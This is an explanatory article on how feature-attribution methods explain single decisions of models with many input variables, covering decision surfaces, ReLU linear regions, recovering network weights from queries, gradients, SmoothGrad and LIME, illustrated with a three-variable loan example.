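# Explaining the decisions of a fitted model that has thousands or millions of input variables

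## What is a decision surface, and what does explaining one decision mean?

Feature attribution is a family of methods within explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of computer models understandable to people. These methods take one output of a model, such as the refusal of a loan or the label "wolf" on a photograph, and give every part of the input a number for how much it contributed. People want these numbers because, as Lundberg and Lee observed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the most accurate models on large modern datasets are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret.

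MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing blood infections, used rules that people had written by hand, and it could list the rules behind a diagnosis. A model fitted to data usually contains only numbers, so its decisions can't be explained by listing rules. The law has begun to require explanations, and *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) cites Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act as one example of an existing right to an explanation.

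### Score, threshold, surface

A fitted model is a function f that takes d numbers, the input variables, and returns one number, the score. An input variable is a single entry of the input, such as an income, a pixel, a word or a DNA base. (Most of the literature says "feature", a word with several other uses.) Fitting means adjusting the function's constants, called weights, until the scores match a set of known cases as closely as possible. After that the weights no longer change, and f is an ordinary formula, though possibly a very large one.

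A threshold then turns the score into a decision. For example, a bank might approve a loan when the score exceeds the threshold. Günther and colleagues set the threshold at zero, so the sign of the score gives the decision. This loses no generality, since one can subtract any other threshold from f beforehand. A model that chooses among many labels computes one score per label and picks the label with the highest score.

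The decision surface, or decision boundary, is the set of inputs at which the decision switches. For a yes-or-no decision, these are the inputs whose score equals the threshold. For many labels, *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between labels i and j as the set of inputs where the two scores are equal, f_i(x) = f_j(x). The surface has one dimension fewer than the space it divides (*Classification regions of deep neural networks*, 2017). With two input variables it is a curve, and with three it is a sheet. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 150,528 input variables, so the surface that separates "wolf" from "dog" has 150,527 dimensions.

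Paiton and colleagues remark that a classifier's decision boundaries describe it entirely. This is true of its decisions, since anyone who knew the whole surface and the label on each side would know the outcome for every possible input. The surface describes the classifier's scores less completely. An applicant just over the boundary and an applicant far over it are both approved, and the surface alone does not show how their scores differ. Attribution methods mostly work on the score, so they explain something a little more detailed than the decision the applicant receives.

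### A function small enough to check by hand

Consider a model with three input variables,

f(x1, x2, x3) = x1·x2 + x3,

and a bank that approves when the score exceeds 1.25. One might read x1 as a declared salary, x2 as the payslips that confirm it, and x3 as savings, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The salary then counts only so far as the payslips back it up, while the savings count by themselves. An applicant at (1, 1, 1) scores 1·1 + 1 = 2, and the bank approves. For comparison take the baseline (0, 0, 0), an applicant with none of the three, who scores 0.

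If every variable must be either 0 or 1, there are eight possible applicants. Only (1, 1, 1) reaches 2; four of the others score 1 and three score 0, all below the threshold. The approved applicant would therefore be refused if any one of the three variables were 0 instead.

If the variables may take values in between, the decision surface is the curved sheet x1·x2 + x3 = 1.25. Where x2 is 1, an applicant on the surface who loses 0.1 of salary needs another 0.1 of savings to stay on it. Where x2 is 0.5, another 0.05 is enough. Because the surface is curved, the rate at which one variable makes up for another depends on where the applicant is on the surface, so there is no general answer to "how much does salary matter?" for this model.

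### Input variables and weights

A model can have millions of input variables, such as incomes or pixels, or millions of internal variables, and writers do not always distinguish the two. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, describe the internal state of a modern algorithm as millions of interconnected variables. Mittelstadt, in his own overview chapter, writes of "millions of features connected in a complex web". Both descriptions refer to the model's internals, not its inputs.

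A model's number of weights can differ widely from its number of input variables. A neural network passes its input through layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum and applies a nonlinear function to it. A network that takes ten facts about a borrower as input variables and has two layers of 1,000 units has 10,000 + 1,000,000 + 1,000 weights, a little over a million. A linear model of the photograph above has 150,528 input variables and one weight for each.

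An explanation by input variables takes the weights as given and describes how the score depends on the inputs. Wachter and colleagues think it crucial to distinguish this dependence on external facts from the model's internal state, because a layperson can reason about the first but has little hope of reasoning about the second. An applicant knows her income, but an individual weight means nothing to her and little even to the engineer. In *Methods Overview*, a chapter of his textbook on interpretable machine learning, Molnar sees no chance of a human following the millions of multiplications behind one prediction of a neural network. Tracing what happens inside the network also has serious defenders, but it explains how the network computes the score rather than how the score depends on the inputs.

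### One decision or the whole model

Explaining one decision of a model is a much smaller task than describing the whole model. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines an explanation of a model f as a second, simple model that approximates f well over some region of inputs. For a global explanation, that region is every input relevant to the task, while for a local explanation it is only the inputs within a distance r of one particular input.

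The loan function shows how much easier the local task is. Near (1, 1, 1), the sum x1 + x2 + x3 − 1 closely approximates f. The two differ by (x1 − 1)(x2 − 1), which is at most 0.01 in size when salary and payslips are both within 0.1 of 1. At the baseline, the same sum gives −1, but the true score is 0. The sum is therefore a good explanation only locally, and a person who receives it without the radius r cannot tell how far to trust it.

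A local explanation can be something other than an approximation, such as a list of similar past cases or a statement of what would have changed the outcome. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) use the word attribution only for a list of d numbers, one per input variable, that divides a single prediction among the variables. An attribution usually divides the difference between the score and the score of a baseline, which is an input or collection of inputs used for comparison. For the loan applicant at (1, 1, 1), an attribution consists of three numbers, which must add up to 2 to account for the whole difference from (0, 0, 0). It seems right to assign 1 to savings, since x3 is a separate term in the formula. The other 1 belongs to salary and payslips together, and the arithmetic alone does not determine how to divide it between them.

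Methods of this sort are post-hoc, meaning that they are applied after f has been fitted and do not change it. Another approach is to fit only models that a person can read, among which Molnar lists linear regression, decision trees and sets of if-then rules. Post-hoc methods apply to any model, so nobody has to give up accuracy to get an explanation. However, the explanation is separate from the model and may misdescribe it. Molnar calls attributions a kind of model on top of the model, and for that reason doubts that they are suitable for justifying high-stakes decisions.

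### Why linear models are easy

"The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself," write Lundberg and Lee, and the linear model is the standard case. Its score is a weighted sum,

f(x) = b + w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wd·xd,

where b is a constant. Suppose a bank gives 0.1 points for every thousand pounds of income, takes off 1 point for every missed payment, and approves above 3. An applicant with £30,000 and one missed payment scores 3 − 1 = 2, and the bank refuses. Weight times value gives +3 for the income and −1 for the missed payment, and there is nothing further to find out. Another £10,000 adds exactly 1 point whatever the rest of the application looks like. The decision surface is flat. As *GLM, GAM and more*, another chapter of Molnar's book, puts the point, the effects add up without interactions, so a single number can hold the whole relation between a variable and the outcome.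 What holds near one applicant holds near all of them, and the local and the global explanation coincide.

Even here, an explanation can report either a variable's weight or its influence on one decision. *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (2023) illustrates the difference with a student's average grade, in which each course counts according to its credits. The credits are the weight and are the same for every student, but a course's influence on one student's average also depends on the grade that student got. Lundberg and Lee measure influence as the weight times the difference between the variable's value and its average, w·(x − average x), assuming that the input variables are independent. By this measure, a course worth many credits has zero influence for a student who got an average grade in it.

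Applied to the loan, this can reverse a sign. Say the average applicant earns £35,000 and has missed 0.4 payments, which makes the average score 3.5 − 0.4 = 3.1. Then income contributes 0.1·(30 − 35) = −0.5 and the missed payment −1·(1 − 0.4) = −0.6. Together they make −1.1, which is the applicant's 2 minus the average 3.1. The income that counted as +3 a moment ago now counts against her. Both figures are right. Measured against no income at all, £30,000 helped; measured against the other applicants, it hurt. (The constant that goes with the second set of figures has to be the average score. Lundberg and Lee print b alone, which is correct only when the averages cancel out.)

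A linear model with very many input variables is only partly readable. Molnar would not call a regression with hundreds of variables entirely interpretable, although one can still read each coefficient separately. Two popular attribution methods, SHAP and LIME, recover the coefficients of a linear model. SHAP averages a variable's effect over combinations of the others, and LIME fits a simple model around the input. Günther and colleagues review the known guarantees for both methods and point out that the guarantees cover only simple functions like linear ones, while people most need explanations for complex ones. The three-variable loan function is already nonlinear. Its "weight" for salary is x2, which is 1 for the approved applicant and 0 at the baseline, so there is no fixed weight to multiply by the value.

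### What people want from an explanation

A person who asks why a model made a decision may want to know what the model relied on, what change would alter the decision, or whether the reason was a bad one. Wachter and colleagues list nearly the same aims for people affected by a decision: to understand it, to have grounds to contest it, and to learn how to get a better result next time.

Attributions most directly address which variables a decision relied on, but "relied on" can mean more than one thing. The approval at (1, 1, 1) relied on all three variables in the sense that the bank would have refused if any one of them had been absent. It did not rely on their full amounts, because savings could have dropped to 0.3 and the score would have been 1.3, still enough for approval.

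How much an input must change to alter the decision depends on the applicant's distance from the surface. Wachter and colleagues describe such changes with a counterfactual explanation, a statement of the values that would have produced a different score with everything else held constant. In their example, an applicant refused a loan on an income of £30,000 would have got it on £45,000. The same is true of the linear bank above, where £45,000 and one missed payment score 3.5. In the attribution, measured against the average applicant, the missed payment lowered the score more than the income did, by 0.6 against 0.5. Yet removing the missed payment alone raises the score only to 3, which is not above the threshold, whereas a higher income alone is enough. The variable with the largest contribution is therefore not the most useful one to change, even in a model with two inputs and no interactions.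 An income of £31,000 with no missed payments would also be enough, but the applicant can't erase a missed payment. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals and considering which variables a person can change.

Judging whether the reason for a decision was a bad one requires knowledge from outside f. An explanation can reveal that a classifier separated wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, a case Molnar recounts in *Goals of Interpretability*, but people recognize snow as a poor reason because of what they know about wolves. The same chapter describes a harder case, a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real because hospitals treated asthma patients earlier and more aggressively, so fewer of them became severely ill. The model had no variable for the treatment. A report that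 asthma had lowered the predicted risk would have been faithful to the model, but a doctor would have been needed to see the danger in it.

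## Why can the whole surface not simply be mapped?

With three yes-or-no variables, the loan function has eight possible applicants, and a table of eight rows holds every decision it can make. For most models, such a table would be too large to fill in. If each of d variables can take k levels, the table needs k^d rows. With ten levels per variable, three variables need 1,000 rows and 20 variables need 10^20. A computer that scored a billion applicants a second would take more than 3,000 years to fill in the larger table. The colour photograph has 150,528 variables, each typically with 256 levels, so the number of possible inputs is more than 362,000 digits long.

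Coarser levels do not help much. Suppose one only keeps each variable or masks it, which means replacing its value with a neutral one. That still leaves 2^d versions of a single input: about a million for 20 variables, and for 300 variables more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. (SHAP averages over combinations of this kind, so its exact computation runs into the same number.)

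These counts rule out a table, but a shorter description may still be possible. A linear model has as many possible inputs as any other, yet its weights and one constant determine all of its scores. A nonlinear model might also have some structure that makes a compact map possible. Theorists have studied this possibility most closely for networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs.

### A surface made of flat pieces

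A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Each unit is therefore either on or off at any given input. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its score is a linear function of the input variables, with one weight per variable. The inputs that share one on-off pattern form a convex polytope, a body with flat sides, and any part of the decision surface inside it is flat. A list of all the polytopes, with the linear function that applies in each, would be a complete map.

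The list can be very long. A network with N units has at most 2^N on-off patterns, as Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, point out. For a single layer there is a sharper formula. Each unit switches along a hyperplane, a flat sheet with one dimension fewer than the input space, and n hyperplanes cut a d-dimensional space into at most

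C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

pieces, where C(n,j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of n. With 96 units and two input variables this comes to 1 + 96 + 4,560 = 4,657.

Arranging the same units in several layers can produce far more pieces, because a layer can fold its input space. For example, two units are enough to compute the absolute value of x, which maps the negative half of the number line onto the positive half. Any pattern the next layer produces on the positive half then appears on both halves of the original line, and each further fold copies the pattern again. Montúfar and colleagues use this construction to derive a number of pieces that a deep network can always reach with suitable weights. For two inputs and three layers of 32 units each, their formula gives 16² · 16² · 529, or about 34.7 million.

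Networks with ordinary weights have far fewer pieces than this. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, show that the extreme cases are fragile. Their example is a network of 3n + 4 units whose output is a sawtooth with 2^n teeth, and adding a little random noise to its weights destroys most of the teeth. They also trained networks on MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and counted the pieces along straight lines through the input space. The count stayed close to the number of units from the start of training to the end.

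The same two researchers then counted pieces on whole planes. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), they predict about N²/2 pieces for N units and two inputs, regardless of how the units are layered. For three layers of 32 units, that is 4,608 pieces, which is close to the single-layer figure and about 1/7,500 of the 34.7 million. Their untrained networks had about as many pieces as predicted. Training them to memorize random points with arbitrary labels, a task where more pieces should help, raised the count only by a small factor.

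However, "surprisingly few" describes the number of pieces along lines and planes, and the input space of a photograph has many more dimensions. For a network with N units and d inputs, Hanin and Rolnick's bound on the average number of pieces grows roughly as N^d/d! when N is larger than d, and is 2^N otherwise. A single layer of 96 units over the 784 pixels of a digit, with its hyperplanes in general position, has all 2^96 pieces, about 8 × 10^28. The finding that real networks are simpler than they could be therefore does little to help list the pieces of a model with many input variables.

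The pieces are also small. Across 10,000 sampled points, Hanin and Rolnick found that the average distance to the nearest boundary stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N during training, where N is the number of units. For 200 units, that is about 0.002 to 0.0075. A local formula is therefore exact in every direction only over a very short distance, though it can remain a fair approximation further out, since neighbouring pieces may have similar linear functions.

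Recent work that enumerates every piece is limited to very few inputs. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (2025) plots all the pieces for small networks with two input variables, and *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) extends exact counts within a bounded box to three. Better software is unlikely to remove this limit. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) proves that, even when all the weights are known, the pieces of a network with one hidden layer cannot be counted in polynomial time (time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size) unless a widely believed conjecture is false. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether the network has more than one piece is NP-hard. The paper also identifies six different definitions of a piece in the literature, under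 which a network with six hidden units that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)) has anywhere from three to seven pieces.

### Recovering the formula from the outputs

A network's weights can serve as a map of its surface. They are a much shorter description than a list of the pieces, because a network with a million weights generates every piece from those million numbers. The engineer who fitted the model has the weights on file. An outsider sees only the scores, and researchers long assumed that these could not reveal the weights because the network depends on them in such a complicated way. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) showed that an outsider can often work out the weights from the scores.

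Their method first queries the network at points along a straight line through the input space. Within a piece, the score changes at a constant rate, so a change in the rate means the line has crossed a boundary where some unit switches. A binary search narrows down the crossing point. The method then uses short lines around that point to find more points on the same boundary, and fits a regression through them to get the equation of the flat sheet they lie on.

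The next step is to test whether the sheet continues far away. A unit in the first layer receives the input variables directly, so its boundary is flat everywhere. The coefficients of the sheet's equation are then the unit's weights, up to a common factor. The boundary of a unit in a later layer bends, and Rolnick and Körding prove that, outside exceptional cases, it bends exactly where it crosses the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer. The weight between the two units can be calculated from the size of the bend.

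A small example makes this last step concrete. Let the first layer consist of ReLU(x1) and ReLU(x2), and let a unit in the second layer switch on when

ReLU(x2) + 0.5·ReLU(x1) > 1.

Where x1 is negative, the first unit is off and the boundary is the horizontal line x2 = 1. Where x1 and x2 are both positive, the boundary is x2 = 1 − 0.5·x1. The boundary bends at x1 = 0, and its new slope of −0.5 means that the connection from the first unit has half the weight of the one from the second. After finding the first layer, the algorithm follows the bent boundaries to find the second layer, then uses both to find the third, and so on.

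Some ambiguity always remains, because reordering the units of a layer does not change the output, and neither does doubling a unit's incoming weights and constant while halving its outgoing weights. Apart from these two ambiguities, the method recovers the network, provided that the boundaries of connected units cross somewhere. If one unit is always off whenever another is on, a slight change in the weight between them may not affect any score, and then no query can determine that weight.

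Rolnick and Körding demonstrated their method on small networks. They recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of networks with two. All the other layers had ten units, and the inputs had 10 or 784 variables. The recovered weights were very accurate, though the method sometimes missed a small fraction of those in the second layer. Rolnick and Körding say their implementation works "in small instances" and that a designer can defeat it by adding noise to the outputs.

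### What theory has added since

Later proofs give firmer guarantees for parts of this, mostly for shallow networks. Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, give polynomial-time algorithms for depth-two networks and many depth-three networks, provided that the weights are in general position. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021) drops such conditions for a single hidden layer, but guarantees only a network that is close on average over normally distributed inputs. *Beyond Overparameterization* (October 2026) gives a guarantee for deeper networks of a restricted class whose units compute powers instead of ReLUs. The algorithm runs in polynomial time for a fixed depth, but the exponent in the bound on its number of queries grows with the square of the depth.

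If standard assumptions in cryptography hold, no efficient method can learn every deep network from queries, even roughly. The argument in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) uses pseudorandom functions, which are easy to compute with a secret key but look random to anyone without it. A ReLU network of modest, constant depth can compute such a function, so an efficient algorithm that could learn all networks of that depth from queries would break the cryptography. This result concerns the worst case, and a credit model fitted to repayment records presumably does not compute a pseudorandom function. But it means that any general recovery method has to rely on some favourable property of the networks people actually fit.

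Another, simpler obstacle does not depend on computing time. In *Finite Probes Suffice*, Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) prove that no finite set of inputs, or probes, fixed in advance can tell all ReLU networks apart. Three ReLUs are enough to build a "hat", a function that rises to a narrow peak and is 0 everywhere else, and a hat can fit between any two neighbouring probes. Networks with smooth units such as tanh cannot form a hat, because their functions cannot be exactly flat in one stretch and then rise in another. For these networks, Sarangi and colleagues show that 2q + 1 probes determine the whole function, where q is the number of weights, and that almost any choice of probes will do. A network with a million weights would thus need 2,000,001 exact scores. Only one function fits those scores, but the theorem does not give a practical procedure for finding it.

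For ReLU networks, Sarangi and colleagues give an approximate result instead. With L layers, a number of random samples proportional to L·q·ln q makes it very likely that any network of the same architecture that agrees with the true one on the samples is also close to it on average. A network that is close on average can still have large errors at a few inputs, and a person who has been refused a loan cares about one particular input. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, find that accuracy at every input requires a number of samples that grows exponentially with both the depth and the number of input variables.

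The hat shows why the number of variables matters so much. Dividing each of d variables into ten intervals splits the input space into 10^d boxes. A ReLU network can have a spike inside any one box and be 0 elsewhere, so ruling out every spike takes at least one sample per box. This is the k^d from the original table, with k = 10. Rolnick and Körding avoid this sampling requirement by assuming that their search finds every boundary, but they acknowledge that it may be hard to hit a boundary that closes on itself with random lines.

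Even perfect knowledge of a network's function does not always determine its weights. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that almost every architecture has a sizeable set of weights that the function does determine, up to reordering and rescaling. They also construct networks that have no superfluous units but whose weights the function does not determine. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) characterizes all the changes that leave a ReLU network's output intact, including some that span three or more layers at once. An explanation that depends only on scores is the same for every set of weights that produces those scores. The ambiguity matters more to researchers who interpret the weights themselves, such as those who trace circuits inside a network.

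### What the full formula would give

Even if the recovery succeeds completely, the outsider knows only as much as the bank's engineer knew from the start, and the engineer was already looking for an explanation. The formula instantly gives any applicant's score and the linear function that applies at that input. But it contains no statement such as "savings matter more than salary for applicants under 30", and the hardness results for counting pieces show that some very simple questions about the function as a whole remain intractable even when every weight is known.

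The local linear function is more promising because it is exact on its piece and has the one form that everyone agrees is easy to explain. But for the photograph, reading all the weights at one per second would take almost 42 hours. The natural remedy is to sort the contributions by size and show only the largest. This may not work in high dimensions, where the total can be spread very thinly over the variables.

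### Many small contributions

Take a linear model with a million input variables whose weights have an average size of 0.001, some positive and some negative. Now change every variable by 0.01 in the direction of its weight, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Each variable contributes 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 on average, which looks like nothing. All the contributions have the same sign, so together they move the score by

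1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10.

If the threshold was 5 points away, the decision has changed.

In this case, a list of the top ten variables explains very little of the change in the score. If the weights are all of equal size, the ten together contribute 0.0001 to a total change of 10, or one part in 100,000. Restoring them to their old values would still leave a change of 9.9999. The list would need 500,000 entries to account for even half of the change. A few larger weights would not help much. Ten weights a hundred times larger than average would put their variables at the top of the list and make them look important, but together they would contribute only 0.01, or 0.1% of the change.

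The score moved this much because the sign of each change matched the sign of its weight. If each variable had gone up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the contributions would have cancelled. With weights of equal size, the score would typically have moved by about 0.01, a thousand times less. Each change is the same size in both cases, so a reader who sees only ten entries, or even a thousand, has almost no way to tell the two cases apart.

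The model in this example is linear, with no bends or interactions, and its weights are known, so the full attribution, a million numbers that sum to 10, is exact. The error comes only from shortening the list and treating the remainder as negligible because each of its entries is. Whoever writes the explanation can easily guard against this by stating what share of the total the list covers. A list of ten variables is a good summary if they account for 90 per cent of the change, but it should not be offered as the reason for the decision if they account for 0.001 per cent.

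Grouping the variables sometimes makes the explanation understandable. If the million variables are pixels and most of the change in the output comes from one corner of the picture, a person can understand "the top left corner contributed 8 of the 10 points" even though no single pixel in it matters much. This requires a few groups that mean something to the reader and account for most of the total. If the contributions are spread evenly over the picture, dividing it into a thousand patches only produces a thousand contributions of 0.01 points each.

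## How do methods read the surface close to one input?

A score that is complicated overall may be almost linear near one input. Several explanation methods therefore fit a linear function to the score, or to the decision surface, in a small region around that input and report the function's coefficients. They differ in how they find the function and how large the region is.

### The gradient

The gradient of a score is the list of its partial derivatives, one per input variable. Each derivative is the rate at which the score changes when only that variable changes by a tiny amount. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) proposed using the gradient of a class's probability to explain the decisions of any classifier. When the input is an image, the derivatives can also be displayed as an image, which *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) calls a sensitivity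 map.

The gradient of the loan function x1·x2 + x3 is (x2, x1, 1), which equals (1, 1, 1) at the input (1, 1, 1). The tangent at that input is the linear function that has the same value and slopes there as the loan function. It is x1 + x2 + x3 − 1, the local approximation from the first section.

At an input on the decision surface, the gradient, which points in the direction where the score rises fastest, is also perpendicular to the surface. For example, an applicant at (1, 0.5, 0.75) scores exactly 1.25 and has the gradient (0.5, 1, 1). With half the payslips, an extra 0.05 of savings makes up for a drop of 0.1 in salary, so the step (−0.1, 0, 0.05) runs along the surface. Multiplying this step by the gradient entry by entry and adding the products gives −0.05 + 0 + 0.05 = 0, which means the two are perpendicular.

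A derivative, like the weight in a linear model, is not yet a contribution, so some methods multiply it by the variable's value. For the applicant at (1, 1, 1), each product is 1. The three products add up to 3, although she scores 2, because the sum counts x1·x2 twice, once for salary and once for payslips. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black pixels have the value 0, the multiplication also keeps a black ball on a white background out of the map, even when the classifier recognized the ball.

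The gradient can be misleading about larger changes. An applicant at (0, 0, 1), with full savings and nothing else, scores 1, and the bank refuses her. Her gradient is (0, 0, 1). Salary and payslips have zero derivatives because neither has any effect while the other is 0, yet raising both to 1 brings the score to 2 and gets her the loan. The gradient is correct about tiny changes, since raising salary and payslips by 0.01 each adds only 0.0001 to the score. But if she used it to decide what to change, she would conclude that nothing could help, because savings, the only variable with a positive derivative, is already at its maximum.

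A derivative can also be zero because a variable's effect has levelled off, or saturated. Suppose another bank counts savings only up to 0.5. For an applicant with savings of 0.9, the derivative is 0, even though she would lose half a point if she had no savings. Saturation also occurs in the many classifiers that turn a score z into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The slope of this function is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the derivatives nearly vanish where the model is most confident. Differentiating z instead of p avoids the problem, unless units inside the network saturate too. Integrated Gradients and similar methods address saturation by comparing the input with a baseline some distance away.

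### Averaging over noisy copies

Sensitivity maps of photographs tend to be speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the background. Smilkov and colleagues favoured the explanation that the derivatives fluctuate sharply over tiny distances, though they also considered that the network might really rely on those pixels or that the gradient might be a poor measure of importance. To illustrate the fluctuations, they moved gradually from one photograph to a copy that a person could not distinguish from it. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for the red, green and blue values of a single pixel changed considerably. One would expect this of a ReLU network, because its gradient jumps at the edges of its small linear pieces.

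SmoothGrad replaces the gradient at x with an average over n noisy copies of x:

(1/n) · [gradient at (x + noise 1) + … + gradient at (x + noise n)].

Each variable in each copy gets its own noise, drawn from a normal distribution. Smilkov and colleagues got good results with a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. For example, the slope of a single ReLU is 0 at x = −0.01 and 1 at x = 0.01. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the average slopes are about 0.46 and 0.54, so the two nearly identical inputs now get nearly identical explanations.

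The evidence that the smoother maps are better is weak. Smilkov and colleagues inspected a random sample of 200 images and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. They judged by eye because there was no correct map to compare with, and a map that neatly outlines a gazelle may look better to a viewer without describing the network any more accurately.

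*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that Seo and colleagues concluded that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient of the model's function. This is hard to accept for an unlimited number of noisy copies of the input, because the average gradient is then exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the model's score. The conclusion is more plausible for 50 copies, because averaging over them reduces independent fluctuations only to about a seventh of their size.

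Averaging does not change the derivatives for the refused applicant at (0, 0, 1). Noise makes the derivatives for salary and payslips positive in some copies and negative in others, and the average is again (0, 0, 1). A variant called VarGrad reports the variance of the derivatives instead of their mean. If the noise has variance 0.01, VarGrad gives 0.01 for salary, 0.01 for payslips and 0 for savings, which picks out the two variables that act together. This fits the review's statement that VarGrad captures higher-order derivatives. But VarGrad gives the same three numbers for every applicant, so it cannot explain why this one was refused.

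SmoothGrad also shares the weaknesses of the method it averages, as *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) points out. If the bank records savings on a scale from 1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, and adjusts the formula so that every score stays the same, the gradient does not change. But the gradient times the input doubles for an applicant with full savings, with or without averaging.

### LIME

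LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), needs no derivatives and works with any model that one can query. It first divides the input into parts that a person can recognize, such as the words of a message or patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels. It then makes many copies of the input with a random selection of parts removed (a removed patch turns grey) and asks the model for the score of each copy. Each copy gets a weight that depends on its distance D from the original,

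weight = exp(−D²/σ²),

where σ is called the width. Finally, LIME fits a linear surrogate g by minimizing the sum, over all copies, of

weight × (f(copy) − g(copy))².

The surrogate represents each part as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is missing, so a part's coefficient estimates how much its presence adds to the score. To keep the explanation short, LIME first selects K parts with the lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to 0, and then fits coefficients for only those parts.

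O'Reilly's *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)* describes a photograph that an image classifier labelled "tree frog". The explanation consisted mainly of the patches showing the frog's face. In a text example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing. For one message, LIME gave large coefficients to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appears in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a pattern peculiar to this collection, and its test accuracy could not have revealed the problem because the test messages came from the same collection.

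The surrogate can explain a decision only in terms of the parts it is given. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of patches can explain. The score may also curve so sharply near the input that no linear function fits, so they suggest reporting the error of the fit alongside the coefficients. Random sampling adds some uncertainty too, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook.

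LIME is closely related to the gradient methods. If the copies are the input plus normal noise and all have equal weight, the coefficients of the best linear fit approach SmoothGrad's average gradient as the number of copies grows. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, mention a similar result by Agarwal and colleagues.

### How the width changes the answer

With three variables there is no need to sample, because the approved applicant at (1, 1, 1) has only eight copies, including the original. Let D² be the number of variables set to 0, and let the surrogate include a constant. The savings then get a coefficient of 1 at any width, while salary and payslips each get

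p = 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)).

This number is the weighted share of copies in which a given variable is present. The salary adds a point only in copies that also have the payslips, so on average it adds p points.

The last column of the table below is for a different bank, which distrusts declared salaries and subtracts 0.6·x1 from the score. At this bank, salary adds 0.4 points for an applicant with full payslips and subtracts 0.6 points for an applicant with none.

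| Width σ | Salary | Payslips | Savings | Salary at the distrustful bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1 | −0.04 |

At the distrustful bank, the same salary helps or hurts the same applicant depending on the width σ. All of these figures are valid, because each is the best linear summary of the score over a different neighbourhood, and the person who sets σ chooses the neighbourhood.

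*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) shows that, for any model, LIME's coefficient for a variable approaches the drop in the score from removing that variable alone as the width approaches 0, and equals the variable's Banzhaf value when all copies weigh the same. The Banzhaf value is the variable's average effect over all combinations of the others. For salary at the first bank, the drop is 1 and the Banzhaf value is 0.5.

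For tables of numbers, the standard LIME software divides the range of each variable into bins, normally four, and draws new cases from the whole range of the training data. Each coefficient is the weight on a statement such as "the salary is in the same bin as this applicant's". Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the explanation depends only on which bins the applicant's values fall in, so it stays the same when a value changes within its bin and can change completely when the value moves to another bin. They also find that a coefficient can be zero at certain widths.

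Their results are more reassuring for linear models, where LIME's coefficients are proportional to the true ones and a variable the model never uses gets 0, apart from sampling noise. For models built from decision trees, they found artifacts that could mislead a user. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), an earlier analysis by the same two researchers, found that LIME's coefficients roughly follow the model's partial derivatives as long as the width is not too large, but advised against relying much on the coefficients' exact values.

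Changing the width would not help the refused applicant at (0, 0, 1). Her salary and payslips are already 0, so removing them has no effect, and LIME gives (0, 0, 1), as the gradient does.

### Approximating the nearest part of the boundary

Vlassopoulos (2019), in *Decision Boundary Approximation*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, raises the same objection with a text message. A spam filter may use thousands of words as inputs, but LIME only removes words that are in the message. If the filter classified a ten-word message as spam partly because it lacked the words of an ordinary message, LIME's explanation could not include this. Vlassopoulos also criticizes LIME for having no rule for choosing the width and for pooling separate parts of the boundary. His example is an input in the middle of a square, where crossing any of the four sides changes the decision. Each side depends on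 only one of the two variables, but LIME fits a diagonal line to all four sides together, and it matches none of them.

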